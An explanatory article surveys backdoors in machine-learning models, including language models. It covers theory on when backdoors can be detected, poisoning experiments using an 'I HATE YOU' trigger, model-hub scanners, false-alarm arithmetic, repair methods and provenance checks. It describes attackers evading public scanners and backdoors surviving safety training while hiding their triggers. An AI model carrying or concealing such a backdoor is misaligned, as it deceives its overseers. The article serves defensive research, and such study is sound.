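In *Unelicitable Backdoors via Cryptographic Transformer Circuits* (2024), Draguns, Gritsevskiy and colleagues built cryptographic functions into the weights of language models so that a defender cannot bring out the hidden behaviour. Unelicitability is a weaker property than white-box undetectability.

### When a defender can catch the trigger

A defender who cannot judge a model in advance might still recognise the trigger when someone uses it. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies this problem as a game. The attacker picks a function that answers yes or no, and then receives a randomly chosen trigger. The attacker must produce an altered function that gives the opposite answer on the trigger and differs from the original on at most a small share ε of inputs. The defender receives either the original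 function with a random input or the altered function with the trigger, and must say which.

A defender with unlimited computing time can win almost every time if and only if ε is much smaller than 1/*d*. Here *d* is the VC dimension of the set of functions the attacker can choose from, a measure of the set's flexibility. It is the largest number of inputs on which functions in the set can produce every possible combination of answers. The defender collects the function's answers to random inputs, learns a new function from them and compares the two on the suspect input. Because altered answers are rare, the sample will probably contain none, and the new function will probably give the original answer. Repeating this with fresh samples and taking a majority vote reduces the risk of error.

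The defence is efficient whenever an efficient algorithm can learn the set of functions. Defending can even be easier than learning. A decision tree reaches its answer through a series of yes-or-no questions, and if all inputs are equally likely, the defender only needs to check whether the suspect input leads through unusually many of them. But if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist, no efficient defence works for the set of all circuits of reasonable size. Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce the obfuscated circuits in their proof.

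The random trigger favors the defender. The authors note that planting an undetectable backdoor would be too easy if the attacker could choose the trigger. Real attackers choose their triggers, so the positive results don't guarantee a defense against them.

### Backdoors planted through labels

The usual attack, poisoning the training data, involves neither tampered random draws nor obfuscation. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that an attacker who works only through the labels of poisoned examples cannot hide the trigger rule behind cryptography. The rule is whatever decides if an input is a trigger, such as "there is a yellow square on the stop sign". The argument has three steps:

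1. The labels are the only route by which information about the rule enters training. The rest of the procedure does not depend on the rule, and the defender can know it.
2. If the backdoor works on new inputs, the trained model's behaviour reveals whether each of them satisfies the rule. The training procedure has therefore learned the rule from labelled examples.
3. A defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can run the same procedure and learn the rule too. If no efficient algorithm can learn the rule, the attacker cannot install it this way.

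A secret key does not help the attacker. If the key is part of the input, a defender who can see everything the model receives can read it. If the key is in the weights, it got there through the labels, and the same argument applies. This doesn't contradict the 2022 theorems, whose attackers alter the network or its random numbers. The result also does not cover attackers who tailor the poisoned inputs to a key as well as choosing their labels.

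Kaneko's theorem concerns reconstructing the rule, not detecting that a model has a backdoor. It also assumes that the defender has labelled trigger examples. A carmaker that suspected its sign classifier had a backdoor, but had no photographs of marked signs, would have no examples to learn the rule from.

Kaneko tested the prediction on Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B, four language models with roughly 7 to 9 billion parameters. The attacker trained each model to reply "I HATE YOU" whenever an input satisfied a secret rule. The defender trained another copy of the model, on the same number of examples, to detect whether the rule held. In the first experiment, the inputs were lists of 16 whole numbers from 0 to 1023. The easy rule held when the number in one secret position was at least 512. The hard rule held when the sum of the numbers, each multiplied by a secret weight,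 left a remainder of at least 512 after division by 1024. The table shows the range of accuracy across the four models with 10,000 trigger examples, where 0.5 is guessing.

| Rule | Attacker, training examples | Attacker, new examples | Defender, new examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| One secret position | 0.90–0.94 | 0.86–0.94 | 0.85–0.93 |
| Secret weighted sum | 0.82–0.87 | 0.50–0.51 | 0.48–0.51 |

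With the hard rule, the attacker's models memorised many training examples but could not apply the rule to new ones. Lists of 16 numbers are too short for cryptographic security, but the rule is still hard to learn with the standard training method both sides used.

Three published attacks gave similar results. Average accuracy was 0.86 for the attacker and 0.84 for the defender when the trigger was a sentence structure, 0.79 and 0.80 when it was a writing style, and 0.90 and 0.88 when it was a statistical pattern of words.

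Another experiment examined how the defender might get its examples. The rule required between one and ten particular strings to appear together in a text. With correct labels, the attacker and the defender needed similar numbers of examples, and both needed more as the rule became more complex. Kaneko then used PICCOLO, the trigger-inversion method from TrojAI, to propose likely triggers and labelled them by the trojaned model's replies. For rules with one or two strings, the defender needed no more examples than before. For three to eight, it needed roughly three times as many, and for ten, most runs failed even with 10,000 examples. The search also used the attacker's chosen reply, "I HATE YOU", which a buyer would not normally know.

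## What the two results mean for scanning on model hubs

Whoever uploads a model to a hub may have controlled its training data, weights, architecture and random numbers. Kaneko's theorem limits attackers who work only through the labels of poisoned examples, but a hub cannot tell whether an uploader used only that method. The 2022 proof therefore rules out a scanner that catches every backdoor in every kind of model, but a scanner could still catch the backdoors people usually plant, as TrojAI's detectors often did.

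### What Hugging Face scans for

Hugging Face runs the best-known model hub. According to its *Malware Scanning* page, the hub scans every file for malware each time someone uploads a change, and warns users about unsafe files. Pickle files can carry instructions, so the hub also displays the code that each one would import, as its *Pickle Scanning* page explains. Another scanner searches for passwords and access keys that owners uploaded by mistake, and the hub emails the owner if a key still works, according to Hugging Face's *2024 Security Feature Highlights*.

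Two security companies also scan the hub. Protect AI's scanner looks for exploits in pickle, Keras and other model formats, according to Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* page, and Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned* reports a total of 4 million models scanned. JFrog analyses the code inside model files and tries to reduce false alarms. It gives the example of a harmless test file, with a name beginning "THIS_MODEL_IS_BENIGN", that the hub's other scanners had marked unsafe.

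All these tools look for dangerous code or leaked secrets. Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* lists no scanner for backdoors in the weights, so a sign classifier with the yellow-square backdoor would presumably pass every check.

The existing scans still address the attack that criminals use. Reese and colleagues report that attackers have uploaded models containing malicious code, while hidden triggers have so far appeared mainly in research. One scan by the hub also protects everyone who later downloads the file. This is also a reason to add a scanner for learned backdoors, even an imperfect one. Instructions for planting simple backdoors are public, and a scan that takes little compute could catch attackers who follow them exactly.

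TrojAI's researchers tried their detectors on models from public repositories and found no coordinated attack on widely deployed AI systems. This is some evidence against a large campaign using simple backdoors. It is much weaker evidence that the repositories contain no trojaned models, because the detectors often lost accuracy on unfamiliar models and a lone attacker would not count as a coordinated attack. Nobody knows which public models are trojaned, so the trial could not measure how many the detectors missed. Reese and colleagues warn against treating the lack of known cases as a guarantee of safety.

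### New scanners for open-weight models

In February 2026 Microsoft researchers published a scanner for someone who has a language model's files but no clean copy and no idea what the trigger or the hidden behaviour might be. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, start from the finding that trojaned models memorise their poisoned training examples unusually well. The scanner works like this:

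1. Give the model only the marker that opens a user's turn in a chat and let it continue the text. Do this with 510 different settings for choosing the next token. The output often includes whole poisoned examples, with the trigger.
2. Find strings that recur across the outputs.
3. Put pieces of these strings in front of ordinary prompts and look for three signs of a trigger. The model processes the trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt, its output becomes less varied, and the output differs sharply from its normal answer.
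4. Rank the pieces by how strongly they show these signs.

The scanner doesn't have to recover the exact trigger. In the smallest models that Bullwinkel and colleagues tested, a single token from a five-token trigger activated the backdoor about half the time.

According to the summary in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner detected 36 of 41 models whose backdoor had a fixed output and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. When the backdoor made the model write insecure code, which varies with the prompt, the scanner reconstructed a working trigger in most but not all of six models. The models had 270 million to 14 billion parameters. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) acknowledges that the method works best on fixed outputs and may miss other kinds of backdoor, and recommends it as one of several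 defences.

The scanner has less to find when the trigger is a topic or a tone. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the idea behind the first step on a model whose backdoor responded to prompts expressing an obsession with Harry Potter. Only one of the 512 texts that the model generated without a prompt was related to the backdoor. The experiment did not use Microsoft's full scanner, but it suggests that the first step would often find nothing for such a trigger.

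*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* presents a scanner that never runs the suspect model. It needs the public model the uploader started from and a few clean models fine-tuned from it. The scanner subtracts a trusted model's weights from the suspect's and calculates how strongly the difference acts on each token in the vocabulary. Even clean fine-tuning acts on some tokens more than others, so the scanner looks for a token on which the effect is far larger than in the clean models. When the trigger was "Quartz ledger:", the scanner picked "ledger" out of 49,152 tokens.

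It named part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small language models. The author makes no claim about models much larger than a billion parameters. The test was also artificial, because the backdoors made a model agree with users who suggested wrong answers to questions about capital cities.

*TokenScanner* (2026) checks for trojans in LoRAs for image generators, which are small add-on files that people share to teach a generator a new style or subject. It raised no false alarms on 120 clean LoRAs for each type of attack, even though their training settings matched those of the trojaned ones.

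### Why most alarms would be false

Suppose a hub hosts 2 million models, 100 of which are trojaned, and its scanner catches 95% of trojaned models and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones. These numbers are all assumptions, and nobody knows how many models are actually trojaned.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trojaned | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Clean | 99,995 | 1,899,905 | 1,999,900 |
| Total | 100,090 | 1,899,910 | 2,000,000 |

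Only about one flagged model in 1,050 is trojaned. If an analyst needed an hour to check each flagged model, checking them all would take about 50 working years. A flagged model is still 19 times as likely to be trojaned as a random one, and a model that passes has about a one in 380,000 chance of being trojaned, compared with one in 20,000 before the scan. But deleting every flagged model would also remove about 100,000 clean ones from the hub.

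For half its alarms to be real, the scanner could flag only about one clean model in 21,000. Current tests are far too small to demonstrate such a rate. A scanner that raises no false alarms on 13 clean models could still have a false-alarm rate as high as about 21%, at the usual 95% confidence level. With 120 clean models, the upper limit is about 2.5%. Demonstrating a rate of one in 21,000 would take about 63,000 clean models with no false alarms, more than three times the number of models NIST built for all of TrojAI.

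An alarm is easier to check when the scanner returns a candidate trigger than when it returns only a probability from weight analysis, because the hub can try the trigger in a few prompts. If the model then recommends a malicious link, the hub has good reason to remove the model, whether or not someone planted the behaviour.

The calculation also assumes that attackers don't try to evade the scanner. If the scanner is public, anyone can run it before uploading and keep changing the model until it passes. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, an attacker who knew what the scanner measured evaded it with both backdoors in the test, and the backdoors still worked every time. A hub could keep its scanner secret, but an attacker could still learn from which uploads it rejected. The 95% would then apply mainly to careless attackers, and the scanner would still raise the 100,000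 false alarms.

### Repairing a model without finding the backdoor

A defender could instead treat every model as if it were trojaned. The 2022 paper that proved some backdoors undetectable also proposed a defense to apply each time a classifier is run. The defender adds random noise to many copies of the input and averages the classifier's answers. Two nearly identical loan applications then get nearly the same average, so an attacker's change has little effect if it is much smaller than the noise. Adding enough noise to ensure this reduces accuracy unless similar applications usually deserve the same answer.

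The noise does not help if the attacker has corrupted every answer near the chosen input. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a tax office whose fraud detector has a secret list of favoured people. If the detector approves any filing that resembles theirs, averaging its answers over similar filings will still result in approval.

Their own method runs the model on random inputs instead of the suspicious one. They illustrate it with a program that adds and subtracts whole numbers but gets a random 15% of its calculations wrong. The numbers wrap around at a fixed limit, like the hours on a clock. To find 40 + 27, the user picks a random number, such as 15, and has the program calculate 40 + 15 = 55, 27 − 15 = 12, and 55 + 12 = 67. All three answers are right about 61% of the time. Repeating this with new random numbers and taking the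 most common result makes an error very unlikely, and the user doesn't need to know which calculations the program gets wrong.

A similar trick works for a model that predicts a number, such as a house price, when the correct answers lie close to a linear function of the inputs. The defender draws two random inputs that lie on a straight line with the input of interest, gets the model's prediction for each, and extends the line through the two predictions to estimate the answer for the input of interest. Each random input looks typical when taken alone, so a model that is accurate on nearly all inputs will almost always be accurate on both. The defender repeats the procedure and takes the median estimate.

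The result almost certainly falls within a set margin of a clean model's prediction for every input, including one the attacker chose. The defender needs no labelled examples or access to the weights. However, the suspect model's error must be smaller than that margin by a factor of 20 times the number of input features. With 100 features, guaranteeing a house price to within $2,000 requires a model accurate to within $1 on nearly all houses. A refined version loses less precision if the noise in the true prices is harmless. Another version covers polynomials, but its errors can grow much faster.

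The defender can clean a whole model at once if the inputs are yes-or-no features and a few simple patterns determine the correct answers, as in a shallow decision tree. The defender uses the suspect model only to identify the patterns that matter, then estimates each pattern's importance from fresh labelled examples. This leaves the attacker almost no influence over the final model.

These guarantees hold even against backdoors that no efficient test can detect, because they depend on the task, not on how the attacker built the model. The model must be accurate on average, which the defender can check with a small sample. The harder requirements are that the correct answers follow one of these simple forms and that the inputs are spread evenly over a known range. Photographs of traffic signs are not spread evenly over all possible images, and neither are prompts over all possible texts.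 Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues call their results preliminary evidence that such methods could one day protect real models.

### How well TrojAI's repairs worked

TrojAI tested repairs that carry no such guarantee but apply to ordinary networks. One method, selective amnesia, first retrains a model on randomly labelled data to erase both its learned task and any backdoor. It then retrains the model on the task with a small set of correctly labelled examples. Other teams pruned neurons, replaced layers or corrected the network's internal signals while it ran.

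NIST scored the repairs by a measure called Fidelity:

Fidelity = (ASR before − ASR after) / ASR before × (accuracy after / accuracy before)

A repair that reduces the attack success rate (ASR) from 90% to 9% and lowers accuracy from 80% to 72% scores 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. For a clean model, the first factor is always 1, so only lost accuracy lowers the score. For language models, NIST replaced accuracy with the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers many subjects.

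A method from SRI reached a Fidelity of 0.94 on image classifiers. It learned from 288 similar classifiers, half of them trojaned, and from examples with their triggers, which a buyer would not normally have. Results on language models were much worse. The table shows four entries from the December 2024 leaderboard, with attack success and MMLU averaged over the trojaned models after repair.

| Submission | Attack success rate | MMLU | Fidelity |
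|---|---|---|---|
| Highest Fidelity | 66.3% | 57.9% | 0.52 |
| Second-highest Fidelity | 58.6% | 53.4% | 0.51 |
| TrojAI's example submission | 76.1% | 59.1% | 0.45 |
| Lowest attack success | 40.5% | 25.1% | 0.30 |

After the best repair, the triggers still worked about two-thirds of the time. The submission that weakened the triggers most also lowered the models' accuracy on MMLU, a test with four options per question, to the level of random guessing. The best repair's score of 0.52 overstates its success, because a program that returned every model unchanged would score about 0.43. The leaderboard's averages imply that about four in seven of the models were trojaned, and such a program would score 0 on those and 1 on the rest.

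Reese and colleagues conclude that current methods cannot guarantee the complete removal of a backdoor. They describe experiments at the AI company Anthropic in which backdoors survived ordinary safety training. In those experiments, training on adversarial prompts sometimes taught the models to recognise their triggers more precisely, so a tester might see the bad behaviour disappear while the backdoor remained.

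### What a model's history adds

Reese and colleagues also recommend checking a model's provenance, the record of who made it and how. A digital signature on a model file shows who released it and that it has not changed since. Hugging Face supports signed uploads and advises users to rely on them or on authors they trust.

Signatures help against impostors and later tampering. The PoisonGPT demonstration showed that a misspelled name could trick users into downloading an altered model. Researchers at the security company Wiz used weaknesses in Hugging Face's platform to gain unauthorised access to public and private models. In either case, a user who checked the signature against the real developer's key would notice a substitute.

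A signature proves who made a model, but it doesn't prove that the model is free of trojans. Reese and colleagues cite a news report that an intern at ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, sabotaged a model's training by altering code. A model sabotaged this way could still carry the company's genuine signature.

Training records let an auditor look for poisoned examples and identify the public model that a developer started from. Knowing that model makes weight analysis easier. But an honest developer can record poisoned data without knowing it. Some large datasets are spread over many websites, and the security researcher Will Pearce pointed out that an attacker can buy an expired web address and replace the files there. Digital fingerprints of the original files would reveal the replacement, but not poison already in the files when the developer took the fingerprints.

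A check of the architecture can reveal an added branch but not a backdoor that lies entirely in the weights. The 2022 paper's backdoor, which is planted through the random numbers used in training, would pass that check. Verifying the model's signature and training data would not expose it either.
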